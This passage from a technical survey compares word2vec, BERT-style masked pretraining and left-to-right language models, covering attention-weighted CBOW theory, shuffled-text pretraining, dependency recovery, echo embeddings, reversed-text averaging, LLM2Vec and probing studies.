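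Take the invented example "the river ___ was steep", with "bank" and "man" as the only candidates. Set the position terms and $g_k$ to zero, and also the placeholder's own weight. (In the theorem the sum includes the hidden position, and a softmax weight is never exactly zero.) Suppose the similarities and weights are as follows:

| Visible word | Similarity to "bank" | Similarity to "man" | CBOW weight | Attention weight |
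|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| river | 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| was | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| steep | 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

With equal weights, "bank" scores $(3+2)/4 = 1.25$ and "man" scores $(1+1)/4 = 0.5$. The softmax gives "bank" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.75})$, about 0.68. With attention weights, "bank" scores $0.5\times3 + 0.4\times2 = 2.3$ and "man" scores 0.1, which raises the probability of "bank" to about 0.90. The similarities are the same, so the whole improvement comes from giving less weight to "the" and "was".

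CBOW could get some of this benefit by learning short vectors for "the" and "was", since a short vector adds little to an average. But the vector would be equally short in every sentence and at every distance from the gap. With attention, the weight on "river" also depends on the other words in the sentence, because the weights have to add up to one.

A single layer of causal attention that predicts the next word also computes a weighted average of scores from visible words, so this result does not depend on masking. In the causal case, the visible words all come from the left, and the query comes from the current word instead of a placeholder. The theorem describes well what attention adds to CBOW, but it is no reason to think that masked models are closer to word2vec than left-to-right models are.

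### What word2vec's vectors measure

If a masked model refines word2vec, it helps to know what word2vec learns. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, answered this for skip-gram with negative sampling. The relevant quantity is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

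$$\text{PMI}(w,c) = \log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

Let $n(w,c)$ be the number of times word $w$ occurs with neighbour $c$, let $n(w)$ and $n(c)$ be their separate counts, and let $N$ be the total number of pairs. For each real pair the training also draws $k$ random neighbours. The part of the objective that involves the dot product $x = u_w\cdot v_c$ is then

$$n(w,c)\,\log\sigma(x) + k\,\frac{n(w)\,n(c)}{N}\,\log\sigma(-x),$$

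where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The first term pushes $x$ up for real pairs and the second pushes it down for random ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives $e^x = n(w,c)N / (k\,n(w)\,n(c))$, and so

$$u_w\cdot v_c = \text{PMI}(w,c) - \log k.$$

Suppose a text yields a million pairs, with "river" as the word in 1,000 of them and "bank" as the neighbour in 2,000. By chance, we would expect two pairs to contain both. If 100 do, that is 50 times the expected number, and the PMI is 3.9. With five random neighbours per real one, training pushes the dot product of their vectors towards 2.3.

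This derivation assumes that every dot product can take its own value, which requires very long vectors. With a few hundred numbers per word, the model can only approximate the best values, and Levy and Goldberg show that errors on frequent pairs increase the loss more than errors on rare ones.

Wibisono and Wang derive an approximate counterpart for CBOW with the full softmax, $u_w\cdot v_c \approx \log p(w\mid c) + \log|V|$, where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. On a toy language of 12 words, the correlation between the two sides was about 0.7. They get a similar but messier formula for the attention layer. Each time two words occur together, this formula adds to their count the attention weight that the visible word received in that sentence, rather than adding one. If all words get equal weight, the formula reduces to the one for CBOW.

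*A Mutual Information Maximization Perspective of Language Representation Learning* (2019) places skip-gram and full-sized BERT in a framework where both maximise the mutual information between two views of a text. For BERT, these views are the hidden word and the sentence around it. The main difference the paper identifies is that skip-gram produces static vectors, while BERT produces token vectors. This matters to anyone who uses the vectors, even if the training objectives are similar.

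### Why linear analogies need stronger assumptions

Word2vec became famous for analogies that work by arithmetic, such as king − man + woman ≈ queen. The link to co-occurrence statistics explains when this should happen. Suppose that, for every context word $c$, the pair "king" and "woman" is about as probable as the pair "queen" and "man". Suppose also that the two words of each pair occur roughly independently given $c$. Then

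$$\log p(\text{king}\mid c) + \log p(\text{woman}\mid c) \approx \log p(\text{queen}\mid c) + \log p(\text{man}\mid c).$$

In CBOW, each of these terms is a dot product with $v_c$ plus a constant, so $(u_{\text{king}} + u_{\text{woman}} - u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{man}})\cdot v_c \approx 0$ for every $c$. If the context vectors point in enough different directions, only a vector close to zero can satisfy this, which gives the analogy $u_{\text{king}} - u_{\text{man}} \approx u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{woman}}$.

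The argument needs two more assumptions to work with attention. It is about output vectors $u$, while the stored word vectors that people take from BERT are input vectors $v$. In CBOW, the step from $u$ to $v$ relies on the fact that "bank" occurs near "steep" exactly as often as "steep" occurs near "bank". Attention-weighted counts don't have this symmetry, because "steep" may get a large weight when "bank" is hidden while "bank" gets only a small one when "steep" is hidden. Wibisono and Wang therefore have to assume that the weighted counts are roughly symmetric. Even then, they obtain analogies only for vectors rescaled by a different factor for each word. To get analogies for the original vectors, they also need these factors to be about equal, as happens when all words attract the same attention, but a layer like that is hardly different from CBOW.

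These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and BERT's input vectors do show analogies. Wibisono and Wang tested them on 9,522 analogy questions against CBOW and GloVe, which also learns static vectors, using co-occurrence counts. BERT answered 72.7% correctly, GloVe 70.8% and CBOW 56.3%. On questions about people and places, GloVe answered 75.9% correctly, BERT 64.1% and CBOW 23.4%.

The comparison is rough, since BERT chooses among about 30,000 vocabulary entries and CBOW among 3 million. Wibisono and Wang therefore prefer measuring how close the computed vector comes to the right answer. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, was 0.58 for BERT, 0.61 for GloVe and 0.56 for CBOW. The theory may help explain why BERT gains so little over GloVe here, but it doesn't explain why BERT did better than CBOW. The derivation also leaves out residual connections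 and position vectors. The test used BERT's stored input vectors, not static vectors distilled from its later layers.

### Pretraining on shuffled sentences

CBOW ignores word order, so if BERT's success came mostly from the kind of information that CBOW uses, a masked model should still perform well after training on scrambled text. Sinha and colleagues tested this with RoBERTa, a version of BERT with an improved training recipe. They trained 12-layer models on Wikipedia and books, shuffling the words of every sentence so that none stayed in its original position. In other versions, they kept some chunks of two, three or four words together. They then fine-tuned each model on normal text.

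There were three baselines. One model read normal text but had no position vectors. Another trained on words drawn at random according to their frequency, so that the words around a gap carried no information about it. A third had no pretraining at all. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Pretraining | QNLI | MNLI | MRPC | SST-2 | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 92.5 | 86.1 | 89.1 | 93.8 | 94.5 |
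| Shuffled, four-word chunks kept | 91.7 | 83.8 | 86.9 | 92.5 | 94.3 |
| Shuffled word by word | 89.1 | 82.6 | 86.1 | 90.4 | 89.7 |
| Normal text, no position vectors | 77.6 | 63.4 | 72.8 | 83.2 | 57.2 |
| Random words | 66.9 | 71.9 | 70.6 | 83.2 | 58.6 |
| None | 62.2 | 65.7 | 70.3 | 82.0 | 56.6 |

Shuffling every word lowered scores by 3.3 points on average. Scores fell by less than five points even on PAWS, which tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing when they use nearly the same words in a different order. Sinha and colleagues conclude that "higher-order" co-occurrence statistics, meaning patterns that involve more than two words, explain most of the success of masked pretraining. They also acknowledge that the benchmarks may instead be too easy to reveal what the models know about grammar.

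The fine-tuning text was in normal order, so the models could still learn about word order from it, and on PAWS they clearly did. When Sinha and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning text too, the word-shuffled model's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 73.3% on PAWS, but only from 82.6% to 79.9% on MNLI.

The gap between the models was larger in tests without fine-tuning. In one test, the models had to choose between the singular and plural form of a hidden verb, in sentences with another noun between the verb and its subject. The normal model was right 91% of the time and the model trained on shuffled words 59%; guessing would score 50%. On a second set of grammatical contrasts, the scores were 88% and 71%. On a third, the two models scored almost the same, but the results varied widely between training runs.

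Probes were less informative. A probe trained to recover which words depend on which scored 80.4 on the normal model and 69.3 on the word-shuffled one. It scored 74.2 on the random-word model, even though that model's training text combined words only by chance. Much of such a probe's accuracy must therefore come from the probe's own training.

The model without position vectors has a handicap that CBOW lacks, so its weak result does not prove that some word order is essential. Every placeholder has the same stored vector, and without positions nothing distinguishes one gap from another. The network therefore has to make the same prediction for all the gaps in a passage, about 61 of them in 512 tokens. CBOW avoids this problem because its window moves along with the word it predicts. Sinha and colleagues found that the model without positions was the worst of all at predicting words in new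 text, worse even than the one trained on random words. It also can't learn about word order during fine-tuning.

Sinha and colleagues also tested a variant that kept the position vectors but shuffled words across stretches of up to 512 tokens, which preserves the same co-occurrences that the model without positions sees. This variant scored 77.6% on MNLI, against 63.4% without positions, which shows how much the handicap matters. Shuffling only inside sentences gave 82.6%, so knowing which words share a sentence added about five points. word2vec gets this kind of local information from its window.

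BERT still differs from CBOW, even if word order matters little. A masked model trained on shuffled text can learn that "false" and "failed" together indicate success, but CBOW cannot learn this because it adds up a separate contribution from each word.

### Order information that survives the shuffle

One explanation for the small losses is that the order of a sentence can usually be inferred from its words. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) used a pretrained language model to search for the most likely order of a shuffled sentence. Shuffling the input lowered scores on nearly all GLUE tasks, but the loss was small or absent once the model had restored a plausible order. Sinha and colleagues anticipated this explanation. A model that guesses the most likely order will misread a sentence like "the man bit the dog", whose meaning depends on its actual order. The agreement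 scores also suggest that their shuffled models did not reconstruct sentences well.

A different reply questions whether the shuffle removed order in the first place. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, found three ways in which some of it survived:

- Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words and split them into tokens afterwards. The pieces of a word like "flightless" stayed next to each other in the right order, which taught the model that neighbouring positions belong together.
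- Short sentences keep some of their original word pairs by accident. If no word of "birds can fly" may stay in place, the only possible results are "can fly birds" and "fly birds can", and each preserves one pair.
- Some words are more common in short sentences than in long ones, so a word carries a little information about where its sentence ends.

Ravishankar and colleagues trained a probe to predict which of two words came first in a normal sentence, using only the words' frozen vectors. With 10,000 training examples, the probe was right 80% of the time for the normal model, 72% for the word-shuffled model and 50% for the model without positions. The shuffled model had evidently learned to keep track of positions, which fine-tuning could then use.

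They also chose harder tasks, including one type in which the model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to, as in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". The names don't help, so the answer depends on who did the explaining.

| Task | Normal text | Shuffled word by word | No position vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (cause and effect) | 61.6 | 59.7 | 55.6 |
| WiC (same word sense or not) | 67.4 | 63.0 | 55.4 |
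| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 77.6 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 62.9 | 55.7 | 52.7 |
| ReCoRD (reading comprehension, F1) | 73.5 | 61.1 | 23.8 |

Shuffling lowered scores by an average of 8.1 points on the six tasks that Ravishankar and colleagues regard as more sensitive to context. WinoGrande and ReCoRD, two of the tasks with the largest losses, come from collections whose makers filtered out examples that simple word associations could solve. This supports the view that GLUE was too easy. But the shuffled model still kept most of the normal model's score on most tasks, and it lost only 4.4 points on WiC, the task closest to distinguishing a river bank from a bank that lends money.

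Word analogies depend even less on natural word order. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) reports a retest of the same family of models on analogies. Shuffling words within sentences changed the results only slightly, sometimes improving them, while removing position vectors caused a large drop.

### From word associations to syntax

Sinha and colleagues contrast co-occurrence statistics with knowledge of grammar. Zhang and Hashimoto (2021), in *On the Inductive Bias of Masked Language Modeling*, argue that masked prediction can lead from these statistics to knowledge of grammar.

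Zhang and Hashimoto first tested a simpler explanation for the success of masking, that some gaps happen to resemble the later task. For example, filling the gap in "I ___ this movie" with "like" or "hate" is almost the same as judging a review. They gave BERT extra masked training on text from three classification tasks, hiding only words that indicate the label, only other words, or words at random. Hiding the label-indicating words worked best. Random masking gave results closer to those from hiding only other words, and both beat BERT without extra training. BERT must therefore also learn something useful from filling in ordinary words.

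Zhang and Hashimoto propose that masked models learn conditional mutual information, which measures how much one word reveals about another when the rest of the sentence is already known. PMI doesn't take the rest of the sentence into account, so "river" and "valley" have a high PMI because both occur in texts about landscapes, even if they are unrelated in a particular sentence. When the other words already reveal the topic, conditioning on them mostly removes this indirect association and leaves the direct dependence between the two words. Zhang and Hashimoto prove that a topic $Z$ can inflate the conditional measure by at most $2H(Z\mid\text{rest})$, twice the uncertainty about the topic that remains after reading the other words.

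A second result connects this measure to training. Let $I$ be the true conditional mutual information between words $i$ and $j$, and $\hat I$ the value computed from the model's predictions $p_\theta$. Then

$$|\hat I - I| \le \mathbb{E}_{x_j}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x_i\mid x_{\setminus i})\,\|\,p_\theta(x_i\mid x_{\setminus i})\big).$$

The right-hand side is how far the masked loss for word $i$ is above its minimum. So a model that predicts hidden words well must also get the dependencies nearly right.

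To find out whether these dependencies match grammar, Zhang and Hashimoto computed them for every pair of words in newspaper sentences, using BERT without any training on grammar. They linked the words into a tree that favours the strongest dependencies and counted how many links agreed with those drawn by linguists. Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues (2021), in *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence*, ran a similar test on 1,700 newspaper sentences. They used a conditional form of PMI, which considers only the words actually present and does not average over alternatives. In the table, the first two columns of scores come from Zhang and Hashimoto and the last from Hoover and colleagues:

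| Source of the links | Up to 10 words | 24 words on average | 1,700 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 28.5 | 9.1 | 22 |
| Neighbouring words | 54.1 | 47.7 | 49 |
| PMI without context | 33.9 | 28.1 | 39 |
| BERT, conditional PMI | 52.4 | 44.8 | 46 |
| BERT, conditional mutual information | 58.7 | 50.6 | not tested |

Zhang and Hashimoto emphasise that BERT scores 58.7, higher than the 55.9 of a classic method that learns grammar from sentences labelled with parts of speech but not parse trees. Hoover and colleagues emphasise that BERT does no better than a baseline that links each word to the next. Their results agree quite well, since conditional PMI scores slightly below that baseline in all three columns. Averaging over alternative words raises BERT's score to three to five points above the baseline.

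That lead is modest, but BERT's conditional mutual information did not only find links between neighbours. It found 59% of the links between a verb and its direct object, compared with 30% for the neighbouring-word rule. Inside number expressions, it found only 51% of the links, while the rule found 93%. Hoover and colleagues' measure was weaker on distant words. With the BERT base model, it recovered 21% of the links between non-adjacent words, barely more than the 19% they obtained from word2vec.

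Every column shows a clear improvement over PMI without context, which supports the idea that masked prediction refines word2vec. Word2vec measures how strongly two words are associated in general, while a masked model measures how strongly they depend on each other in a particular sentence. It is less clear that this requires masking, since Hoover and colleagues got a score of 44 from a left-to-right LSTM trained on far less text.

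### What one layer leaves unexplained

Wibisono and Wang's theorem covers a model that is much weaker than BERT. Consider "It is false that the plan failed, so it was a ___", with "success" and "failure" as candidates, and the three other versions made with "true" and "worked". In their one-layer model, the difference between the two candidates' scores is

$$s_{\text{success}} - s_{\text{failure}} = \frac{\sum_j \theta_j\,(\chi_{j,\text{success}} - \chi_{j,\text{failure}})}{\sum_j \theta_j}.$$

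The denominator is always positive, so the numerator determines which candidate wins. The numerator is a sum with one term for each position, and each term depends on at most one visible word. As with joined forward and backward vectors, such a sum can get at most three of the four versions right, even though the model has access to both sides of the gap. BERT's layers avoid this limit because a nonlinear network follows the attention. Wibisono and Wang replaced that network with a linear step and list this as a limitation of their work.

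The theorem also explains little about the vectors at visible words, which most users of BERT want. In a one-layer model, "bank" contributes the same vector to the prediction in "The bank was steep and ___" as in "The bank was closed on ___". The layer computes a new vector at "bank", but the prediction at the gap never uses it, so training does not directly optimize it. With a second layer, the prediction can use a vector for "bank" that already reflects "steep" or "closed". Wibisono and Wang describe deeper networks as mixtures of mixtures, but only in a brief sketch.

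Even a deep masked model scores words with an inner product, as word2vec does. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that BERT's training amounts to matching words with a representation of the damaged text in this way, much as CBOW matches a word's vector with $h$, the average of the context vectors. After training, users of BERT keep the network that computes the representation and discard the output layer, whereas users of word2vec discard $h$.

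That network keeps learning long after it picks up simple associations. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) describes a four-layer BERT-style model trained on short, simple stories. The researchers tested it at each stage of training on altered copies of the data that preserved only interactions among a limited number of words. Its loss stopped improving within the first 500 training steps on copies with low-order interactions (those among few words), but kept falling until training ended on copies with higher-order interactions. A two-layer GPT-style model also learned interactions of increasing order, so this progression beyond word2vec does not depend on masking.

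## The case that left-to-right models lack only access to later words

A left-to-right model computes the vector at "bank" in "The bank was steep and muddy" without any information about "muddy". According to the third view, this lack of access to later words is the only problem with such models. On this view, predicting the next token already teaches a network what it needs to know about riverbanks and lenders, and early tokens have poor vectors only because the words that settle their meaning come later. If so, a trained left-to-right model should produce good vectors with little or no further training once every token has access to the whole text. Researchers have tried to provide this access by feeding the text in twice, adding a reversed copy, or removing the causal mask.

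Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, illustrate the problem with a query and two sentences to compare it with:

- Query: She loves summer but dislikes the heat.
- Different meaning: She loves summer for the warm evenings.
- Similar meaning: Summer is her favorite but not the temp.

The vectors for "She loves summer" are identical in the first two sentences, so averaging all the token vectors makes these sentences look more alike than they should. Springer and colleagues tested this with Mistral-7B, a left-to-right model with 7 billion parameters, on sentences GPT-4 wrote to the same pattern. The averaged vectors did well when the key difference came in the first half of the sentence, but poorly when it came in the second. On real sentence pairs, averaged vectors also overestimated similarity more for pairs with similar beginnings than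 for pairs with similar endings, in all but two datasets.

### Feeding the text in twice

Springer and colleagues' repair, which they call echo embeddings, leaves the weights and the causal mask alone. They put the text into a prompt twice, for example after "Rewrite the sentence:" and again after "rewritten sentence:", and average only the vectors from the second copy. For the four-token text "The bank was steep", ignoring the rest of the prompt, each token can attend to the following:

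| Token | In the first copy | In the second copy |
|---|---|---|
| The | The | all of the first copy, then The |
| bank | The bank | all of the first copy, then The bank |
| was | The bank was | all of the first copy, then The bank was |
| steep | The bank was steep | all of the first copy, then The bank was steep |

The vector for the second "bank" can use information from "steep", unlike the vector for the first. Vectors in the second copy can also combine cues from both sides of a word. When "It is false that the plan failed" is repeated, the vector for the second "plan" can draw on both "false" and "failed". A bidirectional encoder still offers a little more, because the vectors in the first copy lack information from later words at every layer.

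Springer and colleagues tested whether later words affect the second copy by using sentences with exactly the same beginning and averaging only the vectors of that beginning. These averages have to be identical when each sentence is given once. When each sentence was given twice, the query's average was usually closer to the paraphrase's than to that of the sentence with a different meaning, and only the endings can have caused this.

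They then tested frozen models on 26 datasets from MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, which covers tasks such as search, clustering and judging sentence similarity:

| Model | One copy | Two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.9 | 55.1 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 44.7 | 50.3 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 45.2 | 55.6 |

These gains are large, but access to later words can't be the whole explanation. The last token of a single copy can already attend to everything before it, yet its vector alone gave Mistral a score of only 32.5. When Springer and colleagues asked the model to summarise the text in one word and then took the last vector, the score was 55.0, about as high as with echo embeddings, though it depended more on the exact wording of the prompt. So for a sentence vector, the prompt also has to make the content of the whole text useful for predicting the next word.

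Fine-tuning closes most of the gap. Springer and colleagues gave Mistral contrastive training, which moves the vectors of matching texts together and those of other texts apart, on about 1.5 million examples. Across all 56 English datasets, it scored 64.0 with one copy of the text and 64.7 with two using the last token's vector, and 63.0 and 64.2 using averaged vectors. A fine-tuned last token could in principle represent anything about the text, and Springer and colleagues don't fully explain why a gap remains. One of their guesses is that the last token still relies on the intermediate vectors of earlier tokens, which still can't reflect later words.

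Repeating the text doubles the number of tokens the network has to process and, for long texts, nearly quadruples the number of attention scores it has to compute (36 instead of 10 in the example above). In *LLM2Vec*, BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2024) measured about 64 hours for the whole benchmark with echo embeddings of Mistral-7B, compared with 44 hours with a single copy of the text.

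*Just Pass Twice* (Ewais, Hashish and Ali, 2026) uses the second copy to label individual tokens. This tests the third view more directly because it needs no pooling, so a well-prompted last token can't substitute for the others. The task is to find names and classify what they refer to. In "Paris released a new album", "Paris" refers to a musician, not a city, but in a single pass its vector can't reflect "album".

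Ewais and colleagues added small trainable components to frozen Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and tested them on seven datasets that they had not used for training. The smaller model averaged an F1 of 55.7 with one copy of the input and 70.9 with two. GLiNER-L, a system built on a much smaller bidirectional encoder, scored 60.9, so the left-to-right model beat it only with the second copy. It also needed written definitions of the labels, without which the two-copy version scored 58.3. In one example, the pieces of "Eiffel" in the second copy attended most strongly to "Tower" and to the rest of the name in the first copy. Even with the doubled input, the smaller model ran about 22 times faster than a system that writes out its answers token by token.

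### Averaging with the reversed text

*ReverseEOL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) runs a frozen model on the text twice, once in normal order and once with the words reversed. In "steep was bank The", "bank" comes after "steep", so its vector can reflect that word. Each run prompts the model to give the text's meaning in one word, and the method averages the last token's vectors from the two runs. That token comes after the whole text in both runs, so both vectors can reflect every word, unlike ELMo's forward and backward vectors for a word in mid-sentence.

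The table gives results for LLaMA-2-7B on seven sentence-similarity datasets and 32 MTEB datasets:

| Source of the vector | Sentence similarity | MTEB |
|---|---|---|
| Normal order | 74.9 | 44.6 |
| Reversed order | 71.3 | 44.5 |
| Shuffled order | 65.7 | 43.3 |
| Normal order, average of two prompts | 76.8 | 46.4 |
| Average of normal and shuffled | 76.7 | 48.2 |
| Average of normal and reversed | 78.7 | 49.9 |

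The reversed copy added 3.8 points on sentence similarity and 5.3 on MTEB, and multiplied the running time by 1.96. On MTEB, it also added 5.0 points for LLaMA-2-13B and 4.2 for Mistral-7B. Averaging alone doesn't explain these gains, because combining the two normal-order prompts was no better than using the second alone, which scored 77.2 on sentence similarity and 46.6 on MTEB. Lin and colleagues conclude that reversal helps because it gives each token context it lacked in the normal order. The result for the shuffled copy fits this explanation, since shuffling puts some of the later words before a given token, and it produced about two thirds of the gain on MTEB.

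Another of their results fits this explanation less well. They added a reversed copy to a version of echo embeddings, in which the second copy already has access to the whole text. If reversal only supplied missing access, it should have helped less there. Instead, the sentence similarity score rose 3.9 points, from 75.2 to 79.1, slightly more than without echo. Some of the benefit probably comes from averaging two different readings of the same text, regardless of what each token can attend to.

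### Removing the causal mask

BehnamGhader and colleagues change the model itself, so that afterwards it needs only one copy and one pass. Their recipe, LLM2Vec, has three steps:

1. They remove the causal mask, which lets every token attend to every other token.
2. They train the model briefly with masked next-token prediction. The model has to restore hidden tokens, as BERT does, but it predicts each one from the vector one position earlier.
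3. They apply contrastive training without labels. The network processes each sentence twice, with different parts randomly switched off, and training moves the two resulting vectors together and away from those of other sentences.

If $h_{i-1}$ is the final vector at position $i-1$, computed from the text with the tokens in $\mathcal{M}$ hidden, the loss in the second step is

$$L = -\sum_{i\in\mathcal{M}} \log p(x_i \mid h_{i-1}).$$

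In "The bank was ___ and muddy", the model predicts "steep" from the vector at "was". It already learned to predict the fourth token from the third position during left-to-right pretraining, so it only has to learn to use "and muddy" as well. The placeholder is an underscore because these models have no mask token.

The second and third steps take 1,000 updates each and change only a small set of added weights. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the second step took 100 minutes and the third took three hours on a single graphics processor. The training text came from Wikipedia, which the models had presumably already seen in pretraining. BehnamGhader and colleagues therefore consider it fair to assume that the extra training teaches nothing new except how to attend to later tokens and how to form sentence vectors, which is the strongest form of the third view.

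They compared the steps on 15 MTEB datasets. Each score below uses the best of three pooling methods:

| Version | Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | LLaMA-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal attention | 35.0 | 47.9 | 44.0 |
| Mask removed, no training | 30.3 | 38.2 | 50.1 |
| Mask removed, masked next-token prediction | 42.1 | 48.0 | 53.9 |
| Causal attention, contrastive training | 47.1 | 53.6 | 54.0 |
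| Mask removed, both kinds of training | 52.4 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The full recipe raised scores by 11 to 17 points, but much of that gain came from contrastive training, which also helped models that kept their causal mask and so couldn't use later words. Removing the mask and training the model to use later words added 5.3 to 6.6 points beyond contrastive training alone. For LLaMA-2-7B, removing the mask and training on masked next-token prediction added almost nothing without contrastive training.

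The advantage shrinks further when models are trained on labelled examples. After contrastive training on about 1.5 million of them, models that had gone through the first two steps scored 1.1 to 1.6 points higher on the full benchmark than models with causal attention. Echo embeddings had a similar advantage after fine-tuning, 0.7 points with the last token's vector and 1.3 with averaged vectors.

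### Why Mistral tolerates the change without training

Removing the mask without training hurt both LLaMA models in the table, while Mistral-7B improved by 6 points. The newer LLaMA-3-8B fell from 44.0 to 30.6 on the full benchmark. *Token Prepending* (2024) reports a sentence-similarity score of only 43.7 after a similar change. In tests by Lin and colleagues, LLaMA-2-7B scored 77.2 with the same prompt and the mask in place.

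These failures don't show that the models can't use later words. Echo embeddings improved LLaMA-2-7B without any training, and with them the later words reach a token from positions to its left, as all context did during pretraining. Removing the mask spreads attention weights over the whole text instead of only the earlier tokens, and every layer receives vectors unlike those it was trained on. The LLaMA models seem able to use later words but haven't learned to do so when those words are to the right of the token.

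To see what was different about Mistral, BehnamGhader and colleagues ran a Wikipedia paragraph through each model with and without the causal mask and compared the vectors at every layer. In the LLaMA models, the two sets of vectors had low cosine similarity at almost every layer and position. In Mistral, the similarity was high throughout, as it was for other inputs and other versions of Mistral. BehnamGhader and colleagues speculate that Mistral's developers used some bidirectional attention in pretraining, for example by letting the model read the first part of a text in both directions before predicting the rest. If so, Mistral is a poor example of what purely left-to-right pretraining can do.

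Many language models give a large share of attention to the first token regardless of its content, a tendency called an attention sink. In *Look Both Ways and No Sink*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared strategies for converting models into encoders and found that attention sinks affect how well the converted models perform. This led to a method that converts models without training by choosing a suitable attention mask for each layer. Mistral's tolerance might then depend on how removing the mask affects its sinks, and not on any bidirectional pretraining, but this is also a conjecture.

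Mistral's behaviour matters because much of the evidence depends on it. *Causal2Vec* (2025) compared causal and bidirectional attention in several models and found that many did not benefit from bidirectional attention, while most existing bidirectional methods build on Mistral-7B. *Causal2Vec* instead keeps the causal mask and adds a summary of the text, computed by a small bidirectional encoder, to the model's input.

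### When keeping causal attention does as well or better

Liang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Before Represent*, report a case in which removing the causal mask hurt performance. They trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to produce vectors for searching material in medicine, chemistry and code. In the first stage, the model learns to answer questions through a bottleneck. A few special tokens follow the question, and the answer tokens can attend to these but not to the question, so the model has to compress the question into the vectors at the special tokens. In the second stage, contrastive training adapts the last of these vectors for search.

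The retrieval score was 75.6 with causal attention in the second stage and 64.4 with bidirectional attention. When the first stage was ordinary generative training without a bottleneck, the scores were nearly equal, at 54.9 and 55.0.

Liang and colleagues give two explanations. The model may have learned to compress under a causal mask, so that changing the mask disrupts this ability. Or causal attention may force the model to use its internal knowledge, while bidirectional attention lets it rely on shallow word matching. The first explanation fits the results better, because if shallow matching were the problem, bidirectional attention should also have done worse after ordinary training.

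The test is narrow, because a system built around a causal bottleneck is bound to do worse without its causal mask. The figures are also doubtful. Elsewhere in the paper, 75.59 and 64.35 appear as two different measures of a single model that had only contrastive training. The first is the share of searches that find the right passage among the top ten results, and the second also accounts for the passage's rank. The complete system scores 89.85 on the second measure in the medical tests. The 11-point gap may therefore be a mistake in the table, and it is safer not to rely on it.

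*Prompt tuning*, which trains only a few artificial input tokens (less than 0.001% of the parameters), gives somewhat better support for keeping the causal mask. *Prompt Tuning Can Simply Adapt Large Language Models to Text Encoders* (2025) found that bidirectional attention brought no added benefit with this method, with or without extra training to prepare the model for it. As with the one-word prompts, it may be enough for the last token's representation to combine information from the text it can already attend to.

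### Whether both kinds of pretraining teach the same things

Each of these repairs starts from one pretrained model and changes what its tokens can attend to. This is a good test of whether access to later words matters, and the labelling results leave little doubt that it does. However, it does not compare left-to-right pretraining with masked pretraining.

BehnamGhader and colleagues did include masked models in one test. They trained linear probes on frozen vectors to find phrase boundaries and to recognise names:

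| Model | Phrase boundaries | Names |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 71.8 | 90.1 |
| DeBERTa-large, a later encoder | 85.7 | 95.0 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, causal attention | 88.2 | 96.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, mask removed, no training | 78.2 | 92.3 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, after masked next-token prediction | 91.6 | 97.2 |

LLaMA-2-7B beat both encoders before any repair, even though its tokens had no access to later words. BehnamGhader and colleagues point out that it is much larger than the encoders and was trained on more data. Those advantages could make up for a less suitable objective, so the scores don't show that next-token prediction teaches as much as masked prediction, or the same things. Testing this would require models trained on the same data.

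The short training in LLM2Vec is better evidence for the third view. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the masked next-token prediction step uses 32,000 passages and the contrastive step uses 128,000 sentences. That is too little text to teach a network much about language, so most of what the resulting model knows must come from left-to-right pretraining. But the training does more than give the model access to later words. For Mistral, hiding 80% of the tokens gave the best sentence vectors but kept the model from learning good token vectors, so BehnamGhader and colleagues had to use a version trained with 20% hidden for the probes. They also read each word's vector one position early, where the model had learned to predict it. BERT predicts each word at the word's own position, so the two kinds of model arrange their information differently even after this training.

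Learning to use later words can also weaken a model's use of earlier ones. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) studied several versions of Llama during additional training with bidirectional attention. The models became better at representing the context after a word but worse at using the context before it. Contrastive training helped them keep both abilities. If left-to-right models lacked only access to later words, there would be no obvious reason for them to get worse at using earlier ones.

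## How much of the surrounding sentence a word's vector carries

In "The lawyer questioned the judge", a static vector for "questioned" can reflect only the word itself. A left-to-right model's vector can also reflect "lawyer", and a masked model's vector can reflect both "lawyer" and "judge". In *Spying on your neighbors*, Klafka and Ettinger (2020) measured how much of this information the vectors actually contain.

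### Reading a word's neighbours from its vector

Klafka and Ettinger generated sentences of this five-word form. They trained probes to use one word's vector to answer a yes-or-no question about another word in the sentence. For nouns, they asked about number, gender and whether the noun is animate. For verbs, they asked about tense, whether the verb describes a change or a state, and whether it can also be used without an object, as "melted" is in "the ice melted". They trained each probe on 4,000 sentences and tested it on 1,000.

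Such a test fails if the probed word reveals the answer by itself. The verb "questions", for example, shows that its subject is singular, so Klafka and Ettinger used only past-tense verbs when testing for the subject's number. As a check, they ran the probes on GloVe's static vectors. These scored at chance on every word except the one the question was about, so an above-chance score on the other words must come from context.

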